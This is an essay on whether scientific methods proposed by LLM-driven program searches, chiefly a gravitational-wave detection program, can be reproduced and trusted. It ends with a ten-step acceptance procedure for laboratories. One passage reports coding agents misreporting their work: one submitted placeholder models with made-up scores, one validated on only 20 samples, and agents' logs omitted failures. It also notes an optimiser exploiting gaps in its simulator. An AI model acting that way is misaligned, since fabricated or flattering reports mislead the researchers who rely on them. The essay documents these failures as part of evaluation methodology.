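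The usual remedy is to record the exact version of every package in a lock file, or to distribute a container, which bundles the program with its software environment. Both eventually fail because old versions stop installing on new machines. Somebody then has to adapt the program and needs a way to tell whether it still works.

A reference output provides this. For the node-486 program, it could be two hours of data and a list of every trigger the program should return, with times, ranking statistics and tolerances. Checking a new installation's output against this list would take less than a minute and would expose the SciPy failure on the first run. It would also show whether PyWavelets, the package SciPy's developers recommend instead, is a safe substitute. It might not be, because the wavelet check depends on how SciPy cuts off long wavelets, and PyWavelets may do this differently.

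The program should also catch only the errors it can handle, and report how many candidates it skipped and why. SciPy's developers recommend running code with Python's `-Wd` option before an upgrade, to display warnings about functions due for removal.

### Five runs of one search

Repeating the search is much harder, because a language model's output is partly random. Wang and Zeng ran their search five times, and the best program from each run scored about 5,241, 3,500, 2,500, 1,100 and 900. The second-best run would have ranked behind four of the seven existing searches in their comparison, and the worst roughly matched the seed program, which scored 926. Wang and Zeng nevertheless write that all five runs "demonstrate substantial improvement over baseline performance".

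One of the five runs beat the best existing search. With so few runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a laboratory would need 11 runs if the true rate is 20%, or 45 if it is 5%.

The runs may also have differed in length. The best one lasted for at least 486 evaluations, which leaves at most 391 of the 877 for the other four, or fewer than 100 each on average. This assumes both numbers count the same thing, which might not be true if the numbering includes programs that failed to run. The best run had reached 1,635 after 69 evaluations and 2,613 after 151, so it was not obviously ahead of the others at a similar stage. The search stops when its budget runs out or when its best programs stop improving, so it can end a run during a lull. Some of the weak runs might have caught up if they had continued.

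A large spread also occurs outside gravitational-wave research. Hoppe, Röhrig-Zöllner and Knechtges (2026), in *Algorithmic algorithm development with LLMs*, used OpenEvolve to look for better ways to order the calculations in a tensor network, a set of linked arrays that a computer multiplies together. A good order can greatly reduce the number of operations, and the evaluator can count them exactly without doing the multiplication, so the score has no measurement noise.

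Hoppe and colleagues ran the search 20 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort, with a small open model from OpenAI. Only some of the runs reproduced an earlier improvement over a standard library. They describe individual runs as "highly stochastic", although some regularities appeared across many runs, such as a trend towards better scores with more reasoning. Unlike Wang and Zeng, they did enough runs to describe a distribution, which takes more than five.

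### One step, a hundred times

Wang and Zeng also repeated each of three steps from their best run 100 times. They kept the parent programs and the prompts the same, so only the language model's random choices varied.

| Step | Original score | Average score of the repeats | Share of repeats that improved | Number of repeats this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 47 to node 69 | 1,635 | 1,035 | 89.25% | 83 of 93 |
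| Node 140 to node 151 | 2,613 | 1,647 | 52.81% | 47 of 89 |
| Node 485 to node 486 | 5,241 | 3,275 | 25.00% | 23 of 92 |

The last column is calculated backwards from the percentages. No whole number out of 100 gives 89.25%, but 83 out of 93 does. The percentages therefore leave out between 7 and 11 repeats of each step, most likely because the code never ran successfully. If these count as failures, the shares drop to 83%, 47% and 23%.

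At the last step, the parent program had scored about 4,785, so the average repeat made it about 1,500 points worse. In all three cases, the average repeat scored about 63% of the original result. Some of this shortfall is expected, because Wang and Zeng picked steps that had turned out unusually well, and repeats of an unusually good result tend to be more ordinary.

Wang and Zeng conclude that the breakthroughs arise from "systematic discovery processes rather than fortuitous random variations". They have a point, since a 23% chance of improving on a program that already scores 4,785 is quite good. The search makes ten attempts each time it expands a level of the tree. If each had that chance, at least one would succeed 93% of the time.

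But all the repeats of the last step start from node 485, which the original search took hundreds of evaluations to reach. They are evidence that the search could continue from that node, but not that a new search would reach it, and four of the five runs never came close.

### Why separate runs can end up alike

In their discussion, Wang and Zeng cite "systematic convergence toward similar algorithmic structures across independent runs" as evidence that the method is reliable. In the supplement, they write that different runs explore distinct regions of the space of algorithms, and they take this as a sign of robustness. If similarity and difference both count in the method's favour, neither is much of a test. Readers can't tell from the paper how similar the runs were, because Wang and Zeng trace the techniques through the tree only for the best run.

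Convergence on a design would be good evidence for it if the runs were independent, but they share a seed program, a language model and a page of advice. The advice raised the average score from 1,245 to 2,670, so it influences the code. If five runs all use wavelets and adaptive thresholds, they may just be following the same advice.

The advice can't fully explain the choice of techniques, though. Tikhonov regularization and the Savitzky-Golay filter are among the 24 techniques that Wang and Zeng analysed but aren't in the advice, so they may come from the language model's own tendencies. The advice also includes topological data analysis and reconstructing the signal's "phase space", and neither is among the 24.

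Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, studied such habits by removing selection. They gave a language model a short program for steering an agent around a grid and asked it to modify the program repeatedly for 300 steps, each time starting from the previous version. They accepted every valid program, good or bad. To separate changes in structure from changes in detail, they also reduced each program to a skeleton that keeps the loops and conditions but ignores details such as whether the agent turns left or right.

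They ran 150 such chains, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps. Traditional random edits produced about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between a few programs.

The number of skeletons depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Chains averaged 1.7 skeletons with the prompt "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" and 140 with a request for "exploratory modifications". The number also varied by model, from as few as one with Claude Sonnet 4 to as many as 225 with GPT-5 Mini using reasoning.

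So a language model can keep returning to the same structure even when nothing rewards it. A technique that keeps appearing in a search loop may be useful, or it may be what the model tends to write anyway. But Gurkan and colleagues measured repetition within single chains, in a tiny programming language, and didn't test whether separate chains converge on the same structure. Evo-MCTS also uses a reasoning model, and its prompts require novelty, both of which could reduce this repetition.

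Convergence would be more convincing if it persisted when the advice and the model changed. A laboratory could run some searches with Wang and Zeng's page, some with a page recommending different techniques, and some with none. If the programs that score well on unseen noise compared phases between detectors in all three groups, that would be evidence for the idea.

Hoppe and colleagues found another kind of convergence, towards the existing literature. Their search expanded a four-line starting function to 164 lines. The comments in the code gave no references, so they had to work out where its ideas came from. Most of it was a known approach that removes connections from a graph one at a time, followed by small swaps in the order. The only unusual part was a way of weighting new connections, for which they know of no theoretical justification. They write that without the good test results,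 one could have mistaken it for an error.

They conclude that the study produced known methods with minor modifications and no significantly new algorithm. They used one search system on one problem, and no commercial frontier model, so their result doesn't establish a limit on what search loops can discover. It is still a reason to check whether a program's method is already known before calling it a discovery. Finding an old method again also helps repeatability, because somebody has probably already tested and explained it.

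### What simpler searches find

A search with fewer parts is easier for others to repeat, so it matters whether elaborate searches are necessary. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems. One method samples many independent programs from the language model and keeps the best. The other prompts the model with a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem.

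The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the second did so on six. These counts are rough because ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem.

How people set up a problem mattered more than how the program searched. On one problem, the best bound before these searches was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then reformulated the problem so that the search covered more kinds of function. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

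Hints can also affect how repeatable a search is. One of the problems is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs, the difference could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the gain from Wang and Zeng's page of advice.

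Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) give a partial counterexample in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*. Their method asks a language model for many edits of the best program so far, keeps the best, and repeats. It outperformed plain repeated sampling on two of three problems without using a tree, a population or reflections, so building on earlier successes does seem to help. Removing the hints did no harm on circle packing but made the results much worse on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Beck and colleagues tried three random seeds per method, so these comparisons are uncertain as well.

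All of these are mathematical problems with fast, exact evaluators, and evaluators for detection are neither. Still, Wang and Zeng compared Evo-MCTS only with other elaborate systems. They repeated the last step 100 times, which is roughly one round of Beck and colleagues' method, and 23 of the repeats improved on a strong program. A useful test would be to run 877 evaluations, each on an edit of the best program so far. If this simple method does as well as Evo-MCTS, other laboratories will have far fewer settings to copy.

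Agreement between different methods is also better evidence for a result than agreement between runs of one system. When four search methods all reach 0.3521, the number probably reflects the problem as formulated rather than a peculiarity of any one search.

### When the language model changes

Even an identical search is hard to repeat exactly. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" choices, does not guarantee the same output. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different result. Occasionally this difference changes which word the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards can then be different.

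Beck and colleagues avoided this by running open models on their own machines, with a seed for every response and a setting that makes the output independent of the grouping. Hoppe and colleagues also set seeds, but warn that the model's output may still not be repeatable.

Providers can also change or withdraw commercial models. Wang and Zeng recorded their models by dated version, such as `gpt-4o-2024-11-20`, except the one that wrote the code in the standard setup, which they call "o3-mini-medium". OpenAI has not published the weights of o3-mini, so nobody outside the company can repeat the standard search once it stops offering the model. DeepSeek has published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the reflections, so a laboratory can keep its own copy.

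Switching to another model changes the experiment, as Wang and Zeng's much lower scores with GPT-4o show. A bigger model isn't always better. In single runs on the tensor-network problem, OpenAI's open model with about 20 billion parameters outperformed the one with about 120 billion.

A newer model might do better only because it was trained on the node-486 program, whose full code has been public since August 2025. If it produced a similar program, that program could be memorized. Gideoni and colleagues considered the same problem and point out that their models' training data ended before AlphaEvolve's results appeared.

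A complete record can partly replace a repeatable search. If researchers save every prompt, reply, program and score, others can rescore all the programs with a corrected evaluator and see which scores highest. They can also check every selection made during the search, though they can't learn which programs a different selection would have led to. Wang and Zeng have published the code of their search and offer the experimental results on request.

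They did the five runs and the repeated steps themselves. The most informative rerun by an outside group would use several current models, give every run the same number of evaluations, and report unsuccessful runs too.

### Does it matter if nobody can repeat the search?

There is a good case that a search doesn't have to be repeatable for its result to be trusted. Nobody will ever reproduce the exact sequence of completions that led FunSearch to its 512-point set, but a direct check of the set still proves that it is valid. The node-486 program can't be tested as conclusively, but it is a fixed piece of code, and we would learn more about it by testing it on a new month of noise than by running another hundred searches.

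Such tests showed, without anyone having to repeat the search, that the performance of Hoppe and colleagues' best program varies widely between sets of networks. The search had scored the program on small networks, where it reduced the number of operations by an average factor of only 1.15 compared with the standard library's low-compute setting. On a medium set with much larger arrays, the factor was about 47. On a set with much longer networks, the program was too slow to finish. The search had allowed each program ten minutes on small networks, and this limit did not rule out methods that become very slow on long ones.

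But the search does matter for interpreting the score, since the best of 877 programs is probably ahead partly by luck. Wang and Zeng deserve credit for publishing their weak runs, because a reader who saw only the best run would greatly overestimate the method.

The search matters even more to anyone who wants to use it on a new problem. Wang and Zeng suggest applying Evo-MCTS to drug discovery, materials design and other areas of astrophysics. A laboratory working on these would have no use for the node-486 program and would have to run its own search. Judging by the five runs, it should expect something like the middle result, about 2,500, which is less than half the headline score.

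The same applies when an instrument changes. If the noise in a detector shifts and a matched-filter search becomes less sensitive, its designers can use the theory to adjust the search. Nobody designed the node-486 program, so if it stops working well, its users may have to run a new search, which might not find an equally good program.

An explanation would remove much of this dependence. Anyone can retune Herrmann and Pallez's two thresholds for bin packing without FunSearch, its language model or its random choices. Without a similar explanation of the node-486 program, a laboratory that wants the same gain on a different detector must rely on a search that beat the existing methods once in five attempts.

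## What a laboratory needs before it relies on an AI-proposed method

Scientists rely every day on equipment and software they couldn't explain. Few astronomers know how their numerical libraries compute a Fourier transform, and it rarely matters, because so many people use those libraries that somebody would have noticed wrong answers. So a laboratory needn't reject the node-486 program just because its score is unexplained. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how far a good record can replace an explanation.

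### Is a good record enough?

The argument for relying on a method's record comes from work on large simulations. A climate model performs far more steps than any person could follow, so philosophers of science call it epistemically opaque, meaning that nobody can know everything that matters to its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, argue that scientists can still have good reason to believe the result if it comes from a process that is right most of the time. They call this view computational reliabilism and name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert judgement.

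The best argument for this view is that a stricter rule would exclude too much good science. Gravitational-wave astronomers already use Aframe, a neural network that nobody can inspect line by line. It takes in 1.5 seconds of data from the two LIGO detectors and returns a number for how strongly the data suggest a merger. *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aframe ran live in the second half of the fourth observing run and contributed to 23 public alerts. Template-based searches also found all 23.

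This argument does little to support the node-486 program, because the program doesn't have a good record yet. It has a score on the data that guided the search but no published test score. It also has no history of use, and its code audit was unfavourable.

A record also covers only the conditions in which somebody tested the method. To rely on the method next month, a laboratory has to judge that the noise will be similar in the ways that matter, and which ways matter depends on how the method works. The bin-packing rule c12 had an excellent record on long sequences of items, but a user could not have learned from those results alone that it performs worse than the old rule on short ones. Robustness tests can find such limits, as reliabilists can point out, but no laboratory can test every condition, and an explanation helps it decide which ones to test.

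Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when a lot depends on a decision, people should use models that are interpretable by design rather than opaque ones with an explanation added afterwards. Her strongest argument is that an opaque model can pass its test by relying on a spurious pattern that is also present in the test data. In one of her examples, a neural network for X-ray images had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate.

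The best reply to Rudin is that inspecting code can't replace measurement, because nobody can work out from reading it how often LIGO's noise will look like a merger. Readable code also doesn't provide what she wants, which is a model whose form people can reason about. Wang and Zeng's search only had to produce valid Python that scored well.

Even a well-understood search with a long record can contain mistakes. GstLAL, a matched-filter search, has contributed to every version of the main catalogue of gravitational-wave detections. The methods paper for the latest version, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), describes a correction to the way GstLAL computes the probability that a candidate is real. The old calculation made the odds about 3.6 times too low, so a candidate given a probability of 50% should have had one of 78%. Someone can recognise such an error only if they know what the probability is supposed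 to mean.

Work on Aframe suggests a reasonable middle position. Gupta and colleagues can explain why the network is less sensitive to light binaries, even though nobody can say what each of its weights contributes. Signals from light binaries last up to minutes, and the network processes only 1.5 seconds at a time. This explanation led them to undo, at each frequency, the phase shift that a light binary would produce, which compresses most of the signal into a few seconds around the merger. They repeat this for 100 possible masses, whereas a matched-filter search needs around a million templates. They report that this change makes Aframe's sensitivity to merging neutron stars comparable to that of matched filtering.

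A laboratory often does not need an explanation of every weight or line of code, but it should understand the method well enough to predict when the method's past performance will no longer be a reliable guide. How much more evidence the laboratory needs depends on how it plans to use the method.

### Using a program as a source of ideas

The least demanding use is to take an idea from a program and test it separately. If the idea is bad, the laboratory loses some time. The laboratory needs a score from a sound evaluator and a person who can say what the idea is, but it doesn't need a long record, because no result will depend on the program. For example, an astronomer could borrow the node-486 program's comparison of phases between detectors, write a short program that does this properly, correcting for the wave's travel time, and never run the original again.

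The most impressive ideas of this kind so far are for the detectors themselves. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for new arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beamsplitters. No language model was involved. They simulated a grid of optical parts whose settings determine which instrument it becomes. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. An optimiser then adjusted the settings to improve sensitivity, using about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

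In simulations, more than 50 designs outperformed Voyager, a proposed successor to the current LIGO detectors, even after Krenn and colleagues tuned Voyager's settings for the same task. The largest simulated improvement in sensitivity was 4.2-fold for an all-purpose detector and 5.3-fold for one designed to observe the aftermath of neutron-star mergers.

When the simulator computed the sensitivity at too few frequencies, the optimiser also exploited the gaps by producing designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the computed frequencies. Krenn and colleagues prevented this by using 100 frequencies.

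They then worked out how three of the designs function by removing parts that had almost no effect, simplifying the rest and comparing what was left with known physics. In the design for supernovae, light pushes on mirrors weighing only 10 grams, and this radiation pressure seemed to amplify the signal. To check, they gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass, so that light could no longer move them. The comparison showed that radiation pressure amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while adding little noise.

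Understanding the designs also helped to correct them. The simplified versions had far too much thermal noise from the mirror coatings. Nobody could have worked out from the sensitivity scores alone which setting to change, but Krenn and colleagues knew that a longer cavity allows a wider laser beam, which averages out more of this noise. They raised the minimum length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

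A follow-up, *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), replaces the slow simulator with neural networks. This makes a search faster but adds another possible source of loopholes, so any design found this way needs a final check in the full simulator.

A laboratory shouldn't accept a score from the AI system that proposed the method. In the gwBenchmarks suite for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.7 tested its model of merger signals on only 20 samples from the validation set. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted placeholder models for four tasks, with made-up scores written into the code. When Islam and colleagues ran their own evaluation of the submissions, the best model of merger signals had an error about 30 times the target.

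The agents did much better on some simpler tasks, and one solution contained an idea that physicists could recognise. A newly merged black hole rings at frequencies that depend on its spin χ, which runs from 0 to 1. The frequencies change ever faster as the spin approaches 1, so it is hard to fit a curve there. Five agents simply drew smooth curves through the supplied points. GPT-5.2 changed the variable to

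x = √(1 − χ²)

As χ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, x = √(1 − χ²) goes from 0.141 to 0.045, so this short, difficult stretch becomes about ten times as long and the curve much smoother. The same expression appears in the geometry of rotating black holes. GPT-5.2's typical error was about as small as that of the other five agents, and all six were far below the limit of one part in a million. In this case at least, the more meaningful solution lost almost no accuracy, as Rudin would expect.

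Islam and colleagues mention signal detection only as a possible addition to the suite, so these results don't indicate how well agents write detection programs.

### Controlling an instrument

A test on a real instrument can be quicker and more convincing than any benchmark. LIGO's mirrors need constant small corrections to stay aligned, but these corrections also shake the mirrors and add noise, especially between 10 and 30 Hz. Less noise in this band would help astronomers find heavier black holes and get earlier warnings of neutron-star mergers. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network to make the corrections with less noise.

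The network learned by trial and error in a simulation. At each moment it received scores between 0 and 1 for keeping the mirrors aligned, for limiting its control action between 8 and 30 Hz, and for avoiding artefacts above 40 Hz. Its reward was the product of these scores, so it couldn't make up for a failure on one by doing well on the others. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.63, but their product is 0.08.

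Buchli and colleagues then let the network control the most difficult alignment loop at LIGO Livingston. The network reduced the control noise between 10 and 30 Hz more than 30-fold, and up to 100-fold in parts of that band. They ran the standard controller before and after for comparison. Their networks controlled the instrument for well over an hour across sessions in April, August and December 2024.

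The network's weights don't show how it does this, but that matters less here than it would in a search for mergers. The engineers had stated exactly what they wanted and could measure within minutes whether they were getting it, so they would have noticed if the mirrors had drifted. When a detection program misses a merger, there is no similar sign that it has failed.

Before using the network at the observatory, Buchli and colleagues tested it in simulation with unusual disturbances and with settings that differed from those expected. They also designed conventional controllers with similar predicted performance, but rejected them for the real instrument because they were unstable on their own and reacted very aggressively to disturbances. An engineer can recognise these properties as dangerous from control theory, even when the predicted noise is low.

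The record is only an hour long and covers normal seismic activity, with some variation in the network's noise over time. That seems good enough for supervised trials, but engineers would need to see the controller work during storms and earthquakes before running it unsupervised for months.

### Passing candidates to an established method

A detection program can also look for possible signals that a matched filter or another trusted method then examines. The trusted method rejects most false triggers, so the laboratory mainly needs to know how many the program will produce. Checking them can take considerable work. The catalogue paper *GWTC-5.0* (2026), a companion to the methods paper, includes 1,725 weak candidates from the second part of the fourth observing run. It estimates that about 32 of them, or one in 54, are real.

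It matters whether a new program runs beside the trusted method or restricts what that method searches, because no later check can recover a signal that the program has discarded. Verma, Reza and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network–Guided Parameter-Space Constraints for Gravitational-Wave Searches from Binary Black Holes*, chose the second arrangement to save computing time. They divided a bank of 90,166 templates into four groups and trained a network to pick the group that contains the signal, so the matched filter needs only a quarter of the templates.

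The network picked the right group of templates 93.2% of the time in simulated data when the template bank was divided in the best way. In the other 6.8% of cases, the matched filter would search the wrong group, although a template near the group's boundary might still fit well enough. Before using such a system, a laboratory would have to measure how many signals the system loses, separately for light and heavy binaries and for faint and loud signals. A program that only adds candidates to an existing search doesn't need this test.

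The noise used in the test also matters. In *Deep learning search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence*, Mobilia, Dal Canton and Guidi (2026) ran a matched filter with 5,448 templates, stacked the outputs into an image and trained a small neural network to recognise signals in such images. In Gaussian noise, the network did worse than the matched filter. When they added artificial glitches, it did about as well as a matched filter with the standard test for rejecting glitches. It also remained effective on signals from spinning objects, which the templates didn't include.

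Mobilia and colleagues blame the loss in plain noise on the images, which hold only one value for every 340 the matched filter produces. This explanation is plausible, but when they tried to fix the problem by smoothing the data differently before making the images, the share of signals found fell from 20% to 15.5%.

Those percentages apply at a false-alarm probability of one in 10,000 per image. Mobilia and colleagues' test set for this experiment had about 11,200 noise images of four seconds each, or 12.5 hours of noise, so the threshold depends on roughly one image. They would need at least 700 times as much noise to measure a rate of one false alarm a year. They also say the method still needs a demonstration on real detector data. For now, their results support using it as a first filter at most.

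### Supporting a published discovery

A discovery needs much stronger evidence, because a false alarm may end up in the scientific record. In GWTC-5.0, the LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations estimate a source's masses and other properties only if at least one search gives its signal both a false-alarm rate below one a year and at least a 50% probability of being real. The strictest false-alarm rate in Wang and Zeng's results is 4.3 a month, about 52 a year. Researchers often test established searches at even stricter false-alarm rates. *PyCBC Live search for compact binary mergers* (Trevor, Cabourn Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent changes made the search 1.7 to 2.3 times as sensitive at one false alarm in ten years.

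Analysts can measure such a rate without waiting ten years. They can shift the data from one detector in time by more than a gravitational wave's travel time between the two detectors. A real signal then no longer lines up in both, so any trigger that appears in both is a false alarm. Each new shift provides another stretch of noise.

Seven days of data with 52 different shifts give a year of noise, which would contain only about one false alarm if the rate is one a year. With 520 shifts, analysts would get ten years of noise and about ten false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about a third. This would take the node-486 program around 130 hours on one machine. The true uncertainty would be larger because the same glitches recur in every shift, so starting with several months of data would be better.

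Some searches don't have to be rerun for every time shift. GstLAL measures how noise behaves in each detector and then draws random combinations. MBTA, another matched-filter search, pairs noise triggers from different detectors regardless of when they happened. Both methods need separate triggers from each detector, but the node-486 program computes a single number from both data streams, so its users would have to rerun it for every shift.

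The collaborations measure sensitivity with injections, and every search in GWTC-5.0 analyses the same ones. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (Sharma Chaudhary, Toivonen and colleagues, 2026) describes the collaborations' test for searches that run live. The test replays a week of real data from 2024 with 2,364 simulated mergers, about one every four minutes. A trigger counts as a match if it comes within one second of a merger, so a trigger at a random time has less than a 1% chance of matching, compared with 74% for Wang and Zeng's seed program.

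In the rehearsal's main run, the searches found 332 of the mergers at a significant level. Most of the mergers they missed fell in periods when a detector wasn't working properly, as happens in real life. Aframe went through the same rehearsal as the matched filters.

The rehearsal also includes 82 short bursts that don't come from merging pairs, such as simulated supernovae. GstLAL reported seven of them and MBTA four, each with a probability above 96% of being a black hole merger. PyCBC reported none. This kind of test is especially useful for a program that nobody fully understands, because injections of ordinary mergers can't reveal which other signals it will misclassify as mergers.

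People also check the searches. Two scientists carried out the collaborations' internal review of the search, according to the acknowledgements in *The MBTA Pipeline for Detecting Compact Binary Coalescences* (2025). During live observing, the system also calls in a human expert for each significant candidate. In the rehearsal, the request typically went out 13 seconds after the merger.

Blind tests check the people as well as the software. In September 2010, a small team secretly added a fake merger to the LIGO and Virgo data. The searches found it, and the collaborations spent months analysing the signal and drafted a paper before the team revealed in March 2011 that it was fake. A laboratory could run a smaller test by having one colleague secretly add fake signals to some weeks of data and not others.

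Finally, a new search runs alongside the existing ones. Requiring complete agreement would be unrealistic, because the established searches often disagree. GWTC-5.0 lists 161 probable detections in the second part of the fourth run. All four searches found 53 of them, while 49 came from only one search. Live searches also miss events that a later analysis finds. *GstLAL O4 Online Results* (2026) reports that, during the run, GstLAL identified as significant 88% of the catalogue's events with false-alarm rates below one a year.

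Understanding how a search works is most useful when the searches disagree. Coherent WaveBurst, the search for excess power, was the only one to find the candidate GW240930_234614. *GWTC-5.0* says that this might reduce confidence in the candidate, but it also points out that Coherent WaveBurst can detect binaries with wobbling or elongated orbits, which the templates leave out. This gives a physical reason why Coherent WaveBurst might be right when the other searches find nothing. Nobody could currently offer such a reason for a candidate that only the node-486 program had found.

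In *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning*, Koloniari, Koursoumpa and colleagues (2024) reported eight new candidates, which they found by searching data from the third observing run with the neural network AresGW. The probabilities that the candidates are real add up to 5.94, so about two of the eight are likely to be noise. Koloniari and colleagues also estimated the properties of each source, reconstructed the signals, and stated the range of masses for which the network had enough training examples. They used trial and error to set several of the thresholds for sorting triggers. This is good support for a list of candidates, but a claim that depended on any single candidate would need more evidence.

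A laboratory most needs to be able to explain its method when the method finds a candidate that would be the first of its kind. In November 2025, MBTA found such a candidate, S251112cm, in a special search for objects lighter than the Sun. Nobody has confirmed a merger involving an object that light, and the usual searches didn't find this candidate. Noise would produce a candidate this strong about once in six years. If a program that nobody could explain had reported the same candidate, astronomers would have found it very hard to tell new physics from a fault in the code.

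### What to put in the paper

Readers can judge this evidence only if the researchers report it. The best-known checklist for science based on machine learning is *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024), which 19 researchers from several fields agreed on. Its 32 items cover the goals of a study, the data, the code, the choice of model, leakage between training and test data, uncertainty, and how far the results generalise. Filling it in might have alerted Wang and Zeng to the missing test score for their winning program.

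A program from a search loop needs a few further entries:

- how many candidate programs the search scored, and the best score from every run, including the failures
- the version and settings of the evaluator, including any limit on the timing tolerance
- the prompts, and the exact versions of the language models
- the names of the people who read the final code, and which lines they could not account for

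Journrules on AI use are mostly about disclosure. In January 2023, *Nature* announced that it wouldn't accept a language model as an author and that researchers should document their use of such tools in the methods section or the acknowledgements. Disclosure is useful, but a reader who knows that a model wrote the code still doesn't know whether anyone has checked it. The MBTA paper names its reviewers, which is more informative.

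In gwBenchmarks, Islam and colleagues separately assess whether a submission is valid, how well it performs when somebody else measures it, and what the saved files reveal about how the agent produced it. For the last, they searched the agents' change logs for 21 phrases that would indicate a negative result. The logs of nine of the 13 agents contained none, although some ran to thousands of words. Researchers who work with such agents should therefore keep their own list of what failed.

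Automatic checks of these files are helpful but incomplete. Islam and colleagues had two language models each write a set of checking scripts. On the same kinds of files, one set produced 34 findings about faulty evaluation and the other produced 78. The two sets checked for different problems, so a clean result from one is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### An acceptance procedure for a detection program

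The steps below run roughly from least to most demanding, so a bad program should fail early. A laboratory that only wants ideas can stop after step 3. A laboratory that will send triggers to an established method needs steps 1 to 6, and one that wants to publish a detection needs all ten. In each case, the laboratory should write down the pass conditions before it sees any results.

| Step | Pass condition | Failure it catches |
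|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the program in a fixed software environment on two hours of reference data | Every trigger matches the reference list | A changed library, a damaged listing or a hidden error |
| 2. Audit the code against its labels | Every label fits its code, and all units are consistent | Wrong descriptions, constants in disguise, a tolerance that isn't in seconds |
| 3. Fix the timing tolerance at 0.2 seconds, then move the listed injection times by 13 seconds | The score drops to the level of random triggers | Matches that have nothing to do with the signals |
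| 4. Score the program once on a new month of noise, with PyCBC on the same data | The sensitive distance reaches a minimum chosen in advance | Luck in picking the winner, or an unusually quiet week |
| 5. Remove each component in turn and score again on new data | Every component that stays in the program improves the score | Steps that do nothing or do harm |
| 6. Predict in writing where the program will do badly, then test those cases | It does badly there and works in the cases where the prediction was success | A wrong explanation |
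| 7. Time-shift the detectors to get at least ten years of noise | The stated false-alarm rate holds in both quiet and noisy weeks | Rates that nobody has measured, or statistics that vary between segments |
| 8. Add glitches and bursts that aren't mergers | Few rank above the threshold, and the laboratory knows which kinds do | Confusion between mergers and other events |
| 9. Hide injections in some weeks and leave others empty | The team finds the loud injections and claims nothing in the empty weeks | Judgements that depend on knowing the answer |
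| 10. Run beside existing searches for several months | The program finds the loud events that the others find, and somebody can account for the disagreements | Faults that appear only in live data |

The node-486 program would fail step 2 as it stands, though its labels and units are easy to correct. Step 3 is more important and needs only one run of the program and two rounds of scoring. If the program fails step 3, there is no point in continuing.

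A laboratory also has to repeat tests that a method has passed if the detector noise or the program changes. If LIGO permanently adopted Buchli and colleagues' controller, the low-frequency noise would change for every search. The frequencies that the node-486 program wrongly amplifies could then move, so its users would have to repeat at least steps 4 and 7. They would have to do the same after any change to the program. Trevor and colleagues tested PyCBC Live with a new round of injections after changing it, although the search had already been running for years.
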